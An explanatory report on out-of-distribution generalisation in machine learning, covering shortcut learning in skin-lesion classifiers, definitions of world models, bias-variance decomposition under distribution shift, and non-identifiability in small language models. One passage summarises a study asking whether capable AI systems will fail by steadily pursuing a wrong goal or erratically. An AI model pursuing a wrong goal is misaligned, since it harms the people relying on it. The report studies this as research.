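# Out-of-distribution generalisation as a test of whether AI models capture the world, and why bias-variance theory does not settle the matter

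## What would it mean for a model to capture the world, and how could new data test it?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct answers on data that differ systematically from its training data. It matters in practice because most models end up working in conditions that their makers never sampled. It also matters in theory, because success on unfamiliar data looks like evidence that a model has learned how its subject works, whereas success on familiar data can come from much simpler shortcuts. For example, a network that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and cancerous may have learned what cancer looks like, or it may have learned something about how doctors take photographs.

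### Training and expected error

A model here is a function that takes an input and returns a prediction. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) uses X for the input, Y for the correct answer and f for the model. A loss function ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer. In the simplest case, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training searches the functions that a given design can express for one with a low average loss on a set of examples. It does this by adjusting numbers to bring the predictions closer to the correct answers, and nothing in the procedure refers to causes or mechanisms.

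The examples have to come from somewhere. A distribution is the set of probabilities with which inputs and their correct answers occur in some setting, such as the photographs and diagnoses at one hospital. A model's expected error under a distribution P (Arjovsky's word is "risk") is its average loss over everything P could produce, weighted by probability:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

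R(f) is the in-distribution error if P is the distribution that produced the training data, and an out-of-distribution error if P is some other stated distribution. A model therefore has one in-distribution error but an out-of-distribution error for every other distribution. Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution error" loosely, and it means little unless they name the distribution. Arjovsky gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. New UN documents would test it in distribution, while requests from ordinary users, which have chattier phrasing and different word frequencies, would test it out of distribution.

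Nobody can compute an expected error exactly, so developers estimate it by shuffling the available examples, training on some and measuring the error on the rest, which form the test set. The model can't have memorised the test examples, and they are fresh draws from the training distribution, so the average loss on them approaches the in-distribution error as their number grows. At 90% accuracy, a test set of 1,000 images gives a standard error of about one percentage point, and 100,000 images reduce that to a tenth of a point. But shuffling also ensures that the training and test sets share every quirk of the original collection, so a bigger test set makes the estimate of in-distribution error more precise without estimating the error on any other distribution. The best-known theory of in-distribution error is also limited to a single distribution. It splits the error into bias (the gap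 between the correct answer and the average prediction of models trained on many fresh samples) and variance (how much predictions change from sample to sample).

### What can change

Any difference between the training and test distributions counts as distribution shift. Statisticians separate the cases by which part of the distribution moves.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking inputs to answers, P(Y | X), stays the same. This happens, for example, when children start using a dictation program trained on adults' speech. Their voices are higher, but a given sound still corresponds to the same word.

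In label shift, the frequency of each label, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(X | Y), stays the same. For example, during a flu epidemic far more patients in a waiting room have flu, but flu causes the same cough and fever as in summer.

Concept shift is a change in the rule itself. Arjovsky mentions software whose users' preferences drift over time. A viewer who loved horror films at twenty may avoid them at forty, so the right recommendation changes even though the film and the person are the same.

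### The ruler in the photograph

In 2017 a team at Stanford published a neural network that classified images of skin lesions, trained on about 129,000 images. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the team, told The Daily Beast that it performed as well as the dermatologists it competed against. But he also said it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler beside it. Dermatologists tend to use a ruler only when a lesion worries them, so rulers appeared more often with cancerous lesions in the team's images. Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018) reported the problem in a short letter, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, writing that "the algorithm inadvertently 'learned' that rulers are malignant". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes this line in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*.

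It is hard to know how much the ruler influenced that network because, according to *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network*, the Stanford team never released its data. The same pattern appears in public data, though. In *Interpretations are useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) worked with images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a public archive. By what they call a very rough count, 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones contained some sort of measure, and their networks used this difference.

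Those proportions make the ruler a useful clue. The set held 2,282 malignant and 19,372 benign images, so about 11% of all the lesions were cancerous, compared with about 23% of those photographed with a ruler. A model that ignored rulers would lose useful information on data like these, and training does not push it to ignore them, because training only reduces the average loss.

A link of this kind, which holds in the training data but not in general, is called a spurious correlation. A rule that relies on one to predict well on the training distribution is called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example, in which a simple network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A rule based on shape,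 on the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or on position would solve the task. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than random guessing once position no longer matched shape.

An ordinary test set could not have exposed the reliance on the ruler, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that at one hospital 80% of malignant lesions and 10% of benign ones are photographed with a ruler, and that the test set contains equal numbers of each. The rule "malignant if there is a ruler" is right for 80% of the malignant images and 90% of the benign ones, so its accuracy is 85%. Suppose that another rule, which examines only the lesion, also reaches 85%. On any random split of the hospital's images, the two rules will score the same, apart from sampling noise. At a clinic that photographs every lesion with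 a ruler, the ruler rule calls everything malignant and scores 50%. At a clinic where staff measure harmless moles to track their growth and send suspicious ones straight to surgery, it could score 15%. The lesion rule still scores 85% at both clinics, provided that the lesions themselves look the same.

(The move between clinics does not fall neatly under one kind of shift. If a lesion's appearance settled the diagnosis completely, the right answer for any given picture would be the same everywhere, and this would be covariate shift. Appearance rarely settles it. At the first hospital the ruler also carried some of the doctor's own suspicion, and at a clinic that measures everything it carries none, so the best guess for the very same picture changes as well.)

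*CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) lists rulers among the recurring shortcuts in skin imaging, along with the tone of the surrounding skin and the dark ring that a dermatoscope leaves at the edge of the picture. The ring's shape varies with the device, so it can reveal which clinic took the image. The paper also cites Bissoto and colleagues, who trained a classifier on images with the lesion erased and found that it still beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that identified the hospital from marks such as a metal token on the X-ray, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate. It predicted fairly well without learning much about pneumonia, but did badly on scans from new hospitals.

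### Prediction, world models and understanding

Many would say the skin network needed to learn a world model instead. Definitions vary, but the core idea is a learned representation of the states of some domain and the rules by which they change, usable for more than the training task. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) defines it similarly, as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules of change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) leaves out the rules of change and sets two conditions. A simple function must be able to read the state of the world from the network's internal activity, and no equally simple function may be able to read it directly from the input. The second condition excludes cases where the network has learned only what was already easy to read from the data.

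World models also come in grades. Mitchell describes a scale by Jacob Andreas of MIT that uses the solar system as its example. The lowest grade is a look-up table of memorised answers. The next is a map, which can show which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show where the planets will be relative to one another tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. So if we are told only that an AI model "has a world model", we still don't know which questions it could answer.

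People often conflate three claims about a model: that it predicts well, that it represents the structure of its domain, and that it understands. A model can predict well without representing that structure, and can represent the structure without understanding. As an example of the first case, Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to credit such a table with a model of the game.

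To illustrate representation without understanding, Gupta and Pruthi borrow a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter, in which a huge arrangement of dominoes works as a computer that tests whether a number is prime. Someone enters 641, and one particular domino never falls. A world model that tracked every domino could predict this, but its explanation would be that no neighbouring domino fell either, whereas a person would want to know that 641 is prime. One could reply that a richer world model might include primality among its states, but Gupta and Pruthi think this rescues the idea only by making it harder to refute. The use of "understanding" is also not settled. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) applies it to representations that expose entities, relations and mechanisms, which is close to what other writers mean by a world model.

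Understanding in the stronger sense is a matter for philosophers of science, and error rates are unlikely to settle it. Prediction on familiar data is easy to measure but, as the ruler example shows, is weak evidence that a model captures the world. The rest of this report focuses on the claim about representation and how much a model's behaviour can reveal about it. Behaviour can provide only indirect evidence, since a representation is inside the model.

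### Breaking the correlation

New data can test whether a model has captured the mechanism or only a shortcut if the suspected spurious correlation no longer holds in that data but the mechanism still does. A model of the mechanism should keep working on such data, while one that relies on the correlation should fail.

The choice of data needs care, as the skin images again show. Besides the rulers, Rieger and colleagues noticed a colourful patch in about half of the benign images in their set and in none of the cancerous ones. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malignant image gets a higher cancer rating than a randomly chosen benign one. Their ordinary network scored 0.93 on the full test set and 0.87 on the images without patches. Reliance on the patches can't explain most of this drop, because a second network, trained on no patch images at all, fell almost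 as far, from 0.93 to 0.88. Perhaps the benign lesions with patches are simply easier to recognise. Heat maps showing which parts of the image drove the first network's predictions are better evidence that it used the patches.

Changing the suspect feature without changing the lesion gives a cleaner comparison. Nauta and colleagues, whose work *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) summarises, trained a classifier on images in which only benign lesions had patches. When they pasted patches into malignant images, misdiagnoses rose significantly. *From What to How* (2025) contains a similar experiment on a melanoma classifier built on CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text. Altering the red colouring in the test images cut accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The average of the two figures fell by only about three points,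 so looking at the average alone would miss most of the effect.

In these experiments, the researchers already suspected a particular shortcut and knew which features of a picture should not matter. It is much less clear whether the inference holds more generally. A model that fails on new data may lack a world model, but *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) argues that a model could have an accurate one and still fail in unfamiliar conditions. A model that succeeds may have captured the mechanism, or it may be using a second shortcut that nobody thought to disrupt. It is unclear how many different changes it would have to handle before that difference stopped mattering, or whether any amount of training data could single out the right rule when a wrong one fits equally well. And if a model was trained on much of the internet, it is hard to know whether the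 test data are new to it.

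## What does bias-variance theory explain, and what does it take for granted?

The bias-variance decomposition splits a model's expected error into three parts. Textbooks commonly use it to explain why a flexible model can fit its training data closely and still do badly on fresh examples. The split is exact when the loss is the squared difference between prediction and answer.

### Three averages

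Let D be a training set of N examples from the training distribution P, and let f_D be the model that a training procedure produces from D. Let m(x) be the average correct answer for input x, which statisticians call the regression. If the answers are 1 for a cancerous lesion and 0 for a harmless one, m(x) is the probability that a lesion with appearance x is cancerous.

Fix one input and one trained model, and average over the answers that can occur with that input. Adding and subtracting m(x) inside the square gives

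E[(Y − f_D(x))² | x] = E[(Y − m(x))² | x] + (m(x) − f_D(x))².

Expanding the square also produces a cross term, 2(m(x) − f_D(x)) · E[Y − m(x) | x], which is zero because m(x) is by definition the average of Y at x. The first term on the right is the noise, the spread of correct answers among identical inputs, which no model can remove.

The second term depends on which training set happened to turn up. So average again, this time over all training sets of size N, and write f̄(x) for the average prediction. The cross term vanishes for the same reason as before, which leaves

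E_D[(f_D(x) − m(x))²] = (f̄(x) − m(x))² + E_D[(f_D(x) − f̄(x))²].

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The expected squared error at x is therefore noise + bias² + variance.

Suppose the correct answer at x is always 10, and three equally likely training sets lead to predictions of 11, 12 and 13. The average prediction is 12, so the squared bias is 4. The predictions differ from 12 by −1, 0 and 1, so the variance is 2/3. The squared errors are 1, 4 and 9. Their average is 4⅔, which equals the squared bias plus the variance.

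Bias and variance therefore describe a training procedure rather than any single model it produces. Getting one figure for the procedure also requires averaging over inputs, which are usually drawn from P, just like the training sets. The algebra does not require this choice, but most of the practical advice that people take from the decomposition depends on it.

### The classical trade-off

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, used the decomposition to argue that the neural networks of their day had a basic limitation. A procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same function has no variance, but probably has a large bias. A procedure whose function passes through every training point has no bias at those points, but it copies their noise, so its predictions there vary as much as the answers do. A good procedure has to fall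 between these extremes.

They demonstrated this on points in a rectangle, with a sine curve separating two classes. They trained each method on 100 separate sets of 100 points and measured how the results varied. One method, nearest-neighbour prediction, averages the answers of the k closest training points. As k grew, bias rose and variance fell. Two or three neighbours worked best when the boundary was sharp. When they blurred the classes near the boundary, eight or nine worked best, because averaging more neighbours reduced the noise. Small neural networks behaved similarly, and did best with 15 hidden units (internal processing elements) on the sharp version and one on the blurred version.

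The "dilemma" is that a method flexible enough to learn almost anything is also sensitive to chance features of its sample, and needs a huge amount of data to average them out. Geman and colleagues thought that for hard perceptual tasks, such as recognising objects in real scenes, that much data was out of reach. They concluded that designers would have to build in the important properties, and that learning from experience could at most tune them afterwards. They thought this was especially true of the ability to sort things into categories.

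They gave a small example with handwritten digits. Nearest-neighbour prediction needs a measure of distance between pictures, and the obvious one counts the pixels that differ. By this measure, a 7 can be far from the same 7 moved slightly to the left. They replaced it with how much one picture has to be deformed to match the other, ignoring shifts. This reduced errors significantly, whereas a neural network had done about as well as nearest-neighbour prediction with pixel counting.

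The word "bias" has two meanings here. The new distance measure is an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same data equally well. An inductive bias that suits the task reduces variance while adding little or nothing to the bias term, because the right answer is still among those the method can reach. An unsuitable one adds bias in the statistical sense.

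The paper's forecast about learning has held up poorly. Networks trained on large collections of photographs now recognise objects very well, although many have some built-in structure, such as filters that apply the same operation everywhere in the picture. The paper's argument about extrapolation has held up much better.

### Double descent

If variance always rose with flexibility, test error would trace a U as models grew, and enormous networks that fit every training example exactly would be a bad idea. In practice they often work very well. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) describes a "double descent" curve that covers both cases. Test error first falls and then rises, as in the textbooks, up to about the size at which a model can just fit all its training data. Beyond that size it falls again. (The discovery was partly a rediscovery.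 According to *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks*, researchers using tools from statistical mechanics had already found such curves in the 1990s.)

Bias and total error can both fall while variance rises, as *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out, so the terms have to be measured separately rather than read off the test-error curve. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) did this in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* by training 50 networks of each width on resampled versions of the same data. Bias and variance both fell as the networks got wider, even with only 100 training images. They also noticed that the digit experiments Geman and colleagues reported in 1992 had not fully supported the trade-off. Variance had dipped in the largest networks, which Geman and colleagues had put down to incomplete training.

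Neal and colleagues then split the variance into two parts. The part due to the choice of training examples rose slowly with width and levelled off. The rest, due to randomness in training such as the network's random starting weights, shrank in very wide networks.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, found a slightly different pattern, in which bias falls steadily with width while variance rises and then falls. Their main experiment used a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They repeatedly split the 50,000 training images into halves, trained a network on each half and compared the predictions. The shape of the total error curve depends on the relative sizes of bias and variance. If bias is much larger, total error just falls, which is what they usually saw. When they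 gave some training images random labels, variance grew and double descent appeared. It is less clear why variance comes down again, but they conjecture that regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, is responsible.

These results changed what researchers expect variance to do as models grow, but they did not change the assumption that test data resemble training data. In Neal and colleagues' experiments and Yang and colleagues' main experiment, the error is an average over the distribution that supplied the training sets.

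Some misleading patterns are accidents of one sample and would disappear in the next. Overfitting to these produces variance, which bias-variance theory explains well. The ruler in the skin photographs, however, was associated with cancer throughout the collection. Networks trained on separate random samples of those photographs would all tend to find it, so relying on it need not create much variance. It need not create much bias either, because the ruler is a useful clue on similar photographs.

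### Moving the test point

None of this makes the decomposition false when the distribution shifts. The derivation fixed an input x without asking where it came from, so the identity holds at any test point, however strange. If new inputs and answers come from another distribution Q, independently of the training set, then

expected error under Q = E[noise_Q(x) + (f̄(x) − m_Q(x))² + variance(x)], with x drawn from Q.

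The average prediction f̄ and the variance still come from retraining on samples from P, but the noise and the average correct answer m_Q now come from Q. If only the inputs have shifted (covariate shift), the three terms at each x stay the same and only the weight given to each x changes. If the rule linking inputs to answers has also changed, the bias is measured against a different target.

Someone with data only from P can measure bias and variance where P puts its examples, but this may reveal little about their values elsewhere. Measuring the variance under Q requires a set of inputs from Q but no correct answers, since one can retrain the model several times and see how much its predictions differ. Measuring the bias requires the correct answers too.

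Collecting more data from P may not help either. Many flexible methods are consistent, meaning that their predictions approach the best possible ones as the training set grows, but this guarantee only covers inputs like those in the training set. Geman and colleagues illustrated the limits with their sine curve. Suppose a nearest-neighbour method has learned the boundary inside the rectangle and is then tested on points far to the left or right, where the true boundary continues to oscillate. With few training points, its predictions there depend heavily on which examples happened to lie near the edge. As the sample and the number of neighbours grow, this variance disappears, but the extrapolated boundary settles around the horizontal axis instead of following the sine curve.

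They suggested building in a preference for periodic functions, which would work in this case. But that requires knowing or guessing that the pattern is periodic, and points inside the rectangle can't guarantee that it continues outside.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose each input has two features, x1 and x2, and the true output is y = x1. In the training data, x2 always equals x1. The predictors x1, x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 are therefore all perfect on the training distribution, and a procedure that always returned the same one of them would have zero bias and zero variance there.

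Now let x1 and x2 become independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The first predictor still makes no errors. The second has an expected squared error of E[(x2 − x1)²] = 1 + 1 = 2. The third is off by (x2 − x1)/2, so its expected squared error is a quarter of the second's, or 0.5.

A linear model, w1·x1 + w2·x2, learns the third predictor if it is trained by gradient descent with both weights starting at zero. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. Because the two features are equal in every training example, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so they stay equal and training ends when they add up to 1, at w1 = w2 = ½. This is also the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest w1² + w2² among all those that fit the data.

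Training leads to this solution whether it uses one example (with x1 not zero) or a million. The procedure returns the same predictor every time, so its variance is zero at every input. Its error of 0.5 on the new distribution is all bias, whatever the sample size.

Random starting weights slightly increase the error under the new distribution. Training determines the sum of the weights but doesn't change the difference between them, so their initial difference remains. If the starting weights are independent with mean 0 and variance s², the expected error there is 0.5 + s². The extra s² is variance, and more data from the training distribution doesn't reduce it. On the training distribution, bias and variance are both still zero.

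A different kind of data would solve the problem. One example in which x1 and x2 differ, together with one ordinary example, is enough to determine both weights. Without an example in which they differ, the data give no basis for choosing between x1 and x2, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

### What the extra bias consists of

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, worked out where bias under a shift comes from. They assume that the data contain no noise, and distinguish inputs that both distributions can produce from those that only the new one can. (The set of inputs to which a distribution gives non-zero probability is its support.) With m_P(x) for the correct answer under the training distribution, their split has four terms, each averaged over the new distribution Q:

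| Term | Applies to | Contribution to squared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation shift | inputs in both supports | (m_Q(x) − m_P(x))² |
| Weighted in-distribution bias | inputs in both supports | (m_P(x) − f̄(x))² |
| Interaction | inputs in both supports | 2(m_Q(x) − m_P(x))(m_P(x) − f̄(x)) |
| Support mismatch | inputs only in the support of Q | (m_Q(x) − f̄(x))² |

They call the effect of a change in the rule correlation shift. The second term is the ordinary bias, except that the average gives more weight to inputs that are common under Q. More training data from P, or a more flexible model, can shrink this term, but neither affects the first term, which does not involve the model. The data from P do not restrict the last term unless we also assume something about how answers for familiar inputs carry over to unfamiliar ones. In the two-feature example, the training inputs all lie on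 the line x2 = x1 and the new ones almost never do, so the whole 0.5 is support mismatch.

The interaction term explains how a model that is worse in distribution can be better out of distribution. For now, we treat the correct answer as a probability of cancer. Suppose that, for a photograph with a ruler in it, this probability is 0.9 at the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.5 at a clinic that measures every lesion (the figures are invented). A model that predicts 0.9 has no bias at the hospital, but its squared bias at the clinic is 0.16, all of it correlation shift. Another model ignores the ruler and predicts 0.5, which gives it a squared bias of 0.16 at the hospital. At the clinic, its in-distribution squared bias and the correlation shift contribute 0.16 each and the interaction contributes −0.32, so the total is zero. Reducing this model's in-distribution bias would therefore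 have made it worse at the clinic.

Ramé and colleagues also analysed the variance. They proved that, for networks idealised as very wide and with the training set and starting weights held fixed, variance grows as the new inputs move further from the training inputs. One remedy is to average the weights of several networks, which works roughly like averaging their predictions. This reduces variance to the extent that the networks make different errors, but does not change the bias.

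Their experiments fit this account. They trained networks on clip art, product pictures and photographs of everyday objects, then tested them on artworks. Ordinary training gave 62.9% accuracy, and averaging 20 networks raised it to 67.3%. Averaging did not help on coloured digits, where the link between colour and label reverses at test time. All 20 networks had learned to use colour, so their average used it too.

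Yang and colleagues measured bias and variance on corrupted images by testing the networks from their main CIFAR-10 experiment on CIFAR-10-C, which has 15 types of corruption such as noise and blur. Both were higher than on the clean test images, but bias accounted for most of the error and most of the increase. Deeper networks had lower bias and higher variance on both sets of images.

This doesn't contradict Ramé and colleagues, who associate a shift in inputs with variance. Their theorem shows that variance should grow under such a shift, and it did. The theorem doesn't show that bias will stay small, and images unlike anything in the training set can add to the bias through support mismatch. Ramé and colleagues also used a different kind of network, one already trained on other data and then fine-tuned (trained further).

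The high bias may arise partly because all the networks relied on the same shortcut. But it also includes noise, because Yang and colleagues measured bias against the original labels. If a blur removes whatever distinguished a cat from a dog, even a perfect model could not recover the label, and the resulting error counts as bias. The high bias therefore supports a more modest conclusion, that training on fresh samples of clean photographs or averaging over many networks would have removed only a small part of the extra error.

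### Similar decompositions for language models

Two more recent papers apply this kind of arithmetic to large language models. Neither retrains anything, which changes what the terms mean.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave a fixed model the same task many times (usually at least 30) and split its error into bias and variance across the attempts. The variation came from the randomness in how a language model picks its words and, in the multiple-choice tests, from changing the worked examples in the prompt. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that is variance. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its errors are all inconsistent.

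In their programming tasks, a model has to fix a fault in some software, and a set of automatic tests checks the result. If each test is scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the model passes a given test in a fraction p of its attempts, then the squared bias on that test is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to 1 − p. The error-incoherence on that test is therefore p. Over many tests, it is the average pass rate, with each test weighted by how often the model fails it. A high figure means that most of the failures occur on tests that the model passes on other attempts.

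Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all now superseded. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which might explain the pattern, so the team also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging o4-mini's answers over several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts and did not change bias.

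The paper takes these results as a sign that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But the results have little bearing on world models. A model that used a shortcut every time would show low incoherence, and so would one that had never come across the relevant fact. Holding the trained model fixed also moves some error from variance to bias. In the two-feature example with random starting weights, part of the error was variance because each training run produced a different model. Any one of those models always gives the same output for the same input, so its error-incoherence is 0 and the quirks of its training run count as bias. The benchmarks were also not designed to break a correlation in the training data, so a low error on them would not show how the model got its answers.

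Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, do aim at world models. In their definition, a language model has one if it responds in the same way to all prompts that express the same intent, and differently to prompts that express different intents. To measure this, they split the variance of a model's numerical answers v into three parts:

Var(v) = Var(E[v | intent]) + E[Var(E[v | prompt] | intent)] + E[Var(v | prompt)].

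Dividing these by their total gives three shares that add up to 1. Purpose sensitivity is the share due to differences in intent, articulation sensitivity is the share due to differences in wording, and model uncertainty is the share due to different answers to the same prompt. A good world model should have high purpose sensitivity and low articulation sensitivity.

The tests covered 15 everyday tasks, such as estimating how many trucks a house move requires. Each task had three values of a key quantity (here, the number of boxes), 50 wordings and 50 responses to each prompt, for a total of 7,500 responses per task. Another model produced the wordings by translating the question through two other languages and back into English. The tests were run on five open-weight models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Model uncertainty was the largest share for all five, which is reasonable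 for questions that leave so much open. The largest model generally had the highest purpose sensitivity, but its advantage was often modest and it was also slightly more sensitive to wording.

This measure has more to do with world models than error-incoherence does, and it can count against a model. When the number of boxes rose from 150 to 1,000, the estimates of an 8-billion-parameter model hardly changed, so it is hard to believe that the model was representing boxes and trucks in any useful way. A good score is much weaker evidence, because the formula measures variance but not bias. It doesn't include the correct answer, so a model whose answers were all double the correct figures would get the same three shares as one that got them all right.

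Kunievsky and Evans deliberately leave out correctness. They would credit a model with a coherent world model even if it was trained only on economic data from 2020 and might answer questions about 2023 with outdated but consistent figures. That seems fair for a model whose information is merely old. But by the same reasoning, a model that consistently used a shortcut would also get credit. If a language model judged skin lesions from written descriptions and called every lesion with a ruler beside it malignant, its verdicts would stay the same however the descriptions were reworded, as long as they still mentioned the ruler.

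## Why can models with the same test error behave differently on new inputs?

Two models can have the same test error, even zero, and still make different predictions on every input of a kind that never appeared in training. Philosophers were discussing a version of this problem long before it arose in machine learning.

### Grue and the red pixel

In 1946 Nelson Goodman posed what he called the new riddle of induction. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) retell it with an updated date in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on. Every emerald anyone has examined was green, and so also grue. The evidence fits "emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "emeralds are green", although the two predict different colours for 2031.

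Goodman argued that if we prefer the simpler hypothesis, our choice will depend on which words we start with. "Grue" seems more complicated to us because its definition brings in an arbitrary date. But people who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define green as "grue until 1 January 2030 and bleen after that", so our hypothesis would look arbitrary to them.

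Aaronson and colleagues give a machine-learning example. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. We want the network to learn x, but it might instead learn x XOR y, which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. The two rules give the same answer whenever the pixel is red. When it is yellow, the XOR rule labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

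Nobody seriously expects an image classifier to fail like this, but it is hard to explain why one wouldn't. A network can represent the two rules about equally easily. Both rules fit the training photographs perfectly, and they would also fit a million more photographs with red pixels.

### Prompts that the grammar forbids

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, built a small experiment to measure what a model does beyond its training data. They used an artificial language defined by two rules, that each string has equal numbers of a's and b's and that no a comes after a b. Its strings include ab, aabb and aaabbb. They trained a small transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) to predict the next letter in such strings, up to a length of 256.

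They then prompted it with every possible sequence of eight a's and b's. Only five of these 256 prompts can begin a valid string. The other 251 either have an a after a b or already contain more b's than a's, so no continuation can satisfy both rules. But a model can still make the numbers of a's and b's equal. Given bbaab, for example, it could add an a.

The transformer followed the equal-count rule on 43.7% of the forbidden prompts, averaged over 20 training runs. Reizinger and colleagues set the chance baseline at zero, based on an untrained network, but this seems too low. A model that ended every string immediately would score 27.5%, because 69 of the 251 prompts already have four of each letter.

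They also trained two other sets of models, which saw some forbidden prompts as well as the ordinary strings. In the helpful version, the completions of these prompts made the counts equal. In the poisoned version, they left one letter ahead by one. The extra training scored only the completions, so it did not teach the models to produce forbidden openings themselves. The appendix to *Position* gives the results:

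| Training | Loss on valid strings | Forbidden prompts completed with equal counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With poisoned data | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With helpful data | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses differ slightly, and the model trained with helpful data had the lowest. But the differences are about as small as those between runs of the same kind, and nobody could have predicted from them that one model would follow the rule most of the time and another never would. The helpful and poisoned models received information that valid strings don't contain, so the comparison shows which behaviours are compatible with a low loss, but little about how often ordinary training would produce them.

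The reason lies in how the loss is averaged. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (here, a letter or an end marker), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over whole strings, this loss exceeds the lowest possible value by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)),

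where p(s) is the true probability of string s and q(s) is the model's. Any string with a forbidden opening has p(s) = 0, so it adds nothing to the sum, whatever the model does after that opening. This remains true with unlimited training data. How the model completes forbidden prompts is therefore non-identifiable.

The data also give no reason to keep the equal-count rule in particular. Since the training objective does not favour one rule over another, Reizinger and colleagues attribute the transformer's tendency to keep the equal-count rule to inductive bias.

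*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry et al., 2024) tested whether this bias is unique to transformers. On the same language, a transformer kept the equal-count rule on 66% of forbidden prompts, an LSTM (an older design that reads text one step at a time) on 38%, and Mamba (a newer rival to the transformer) on 30%. These are the highest accuracies each model reached, which may be why the transformer's figure is higher than in the first experiment. All three models were perfect on permitted prompts, and the transformer's loss was slightly higher than the others'. Mamba did hardly better than a simple linear model, which ended every string and scored the 27.5% expected from doing so.

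The ranking reversed on another language, in which some b's come before an even number of a's. The LSTM followed the even-number rule on all the forbidden prompts, while the transformer followed it on only 7%. The transformer also failed on most permitted prompts, even though its loss was 0.039 and the LSTM's was 0.037. Nearly equal losses therefore don't rule out a failure on familiar inputs either. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that transformers have difficulty tracking whether a count is odd or even.

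Mészáros and colleagues followed the transformer's training on the first language and found that it learned the order of the letters before the equal counts. They take this as a sign that the transformer is biased towards simpler rules. They also describe an ideal predictor that weights every possible explanation by 2 to the power −K, where K is the length of the shortest program that implements the explanation. On forbidden prompts, the predictor's output depends on these weights even after unlimited training data. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, so Goodman's question about which vocabulary to start from applies here too.

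### Abilities that barely affect the loss

Almost any string has some probability of occurring in real text, however small, so the best model is unique in theory. But in practice a model can come extremely close to the lowest possible loss and still lack an important ability.

Reizinger and colleagues prove this for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If a prompt pairs "Gandhi was" with "Indian" and "Jefferson was" with "American", a model with this ability will give a nationality for the next name. Their proof takes such a model and changes its output only on prompts with this structure. On those prompts, it lowers the probability of the best answer to just below the average of the top two and raises the second-best to just above it, so the wrong answer becomes slightly more likely.

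Suppose a model assigns the true probabilities to two answers, 0.9 to the correct one and 0.1 to the runner-up. The model is then changed so that both probabilities are close to 0.5 and it picks the wrong answer. Its average loss on such prompts rises by about 0.37. If these prompts make up one in a million strings, its overall loss rises by about 0.0000004, which no ordinary evaluation would detect. In a simplified model of text, such prompts become exponentially rarer as the number of examples in them grows. So for any tolerance on overall loss, there is a prompt length at which a model can lose the ability to answer correctly and stay within that tolerance.

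This proves only that such models exist, not that training would find one. Language models do learn from examples in their prompts, but their low loss cannot fully explain this ability, because a model without it could have practically the same loss.

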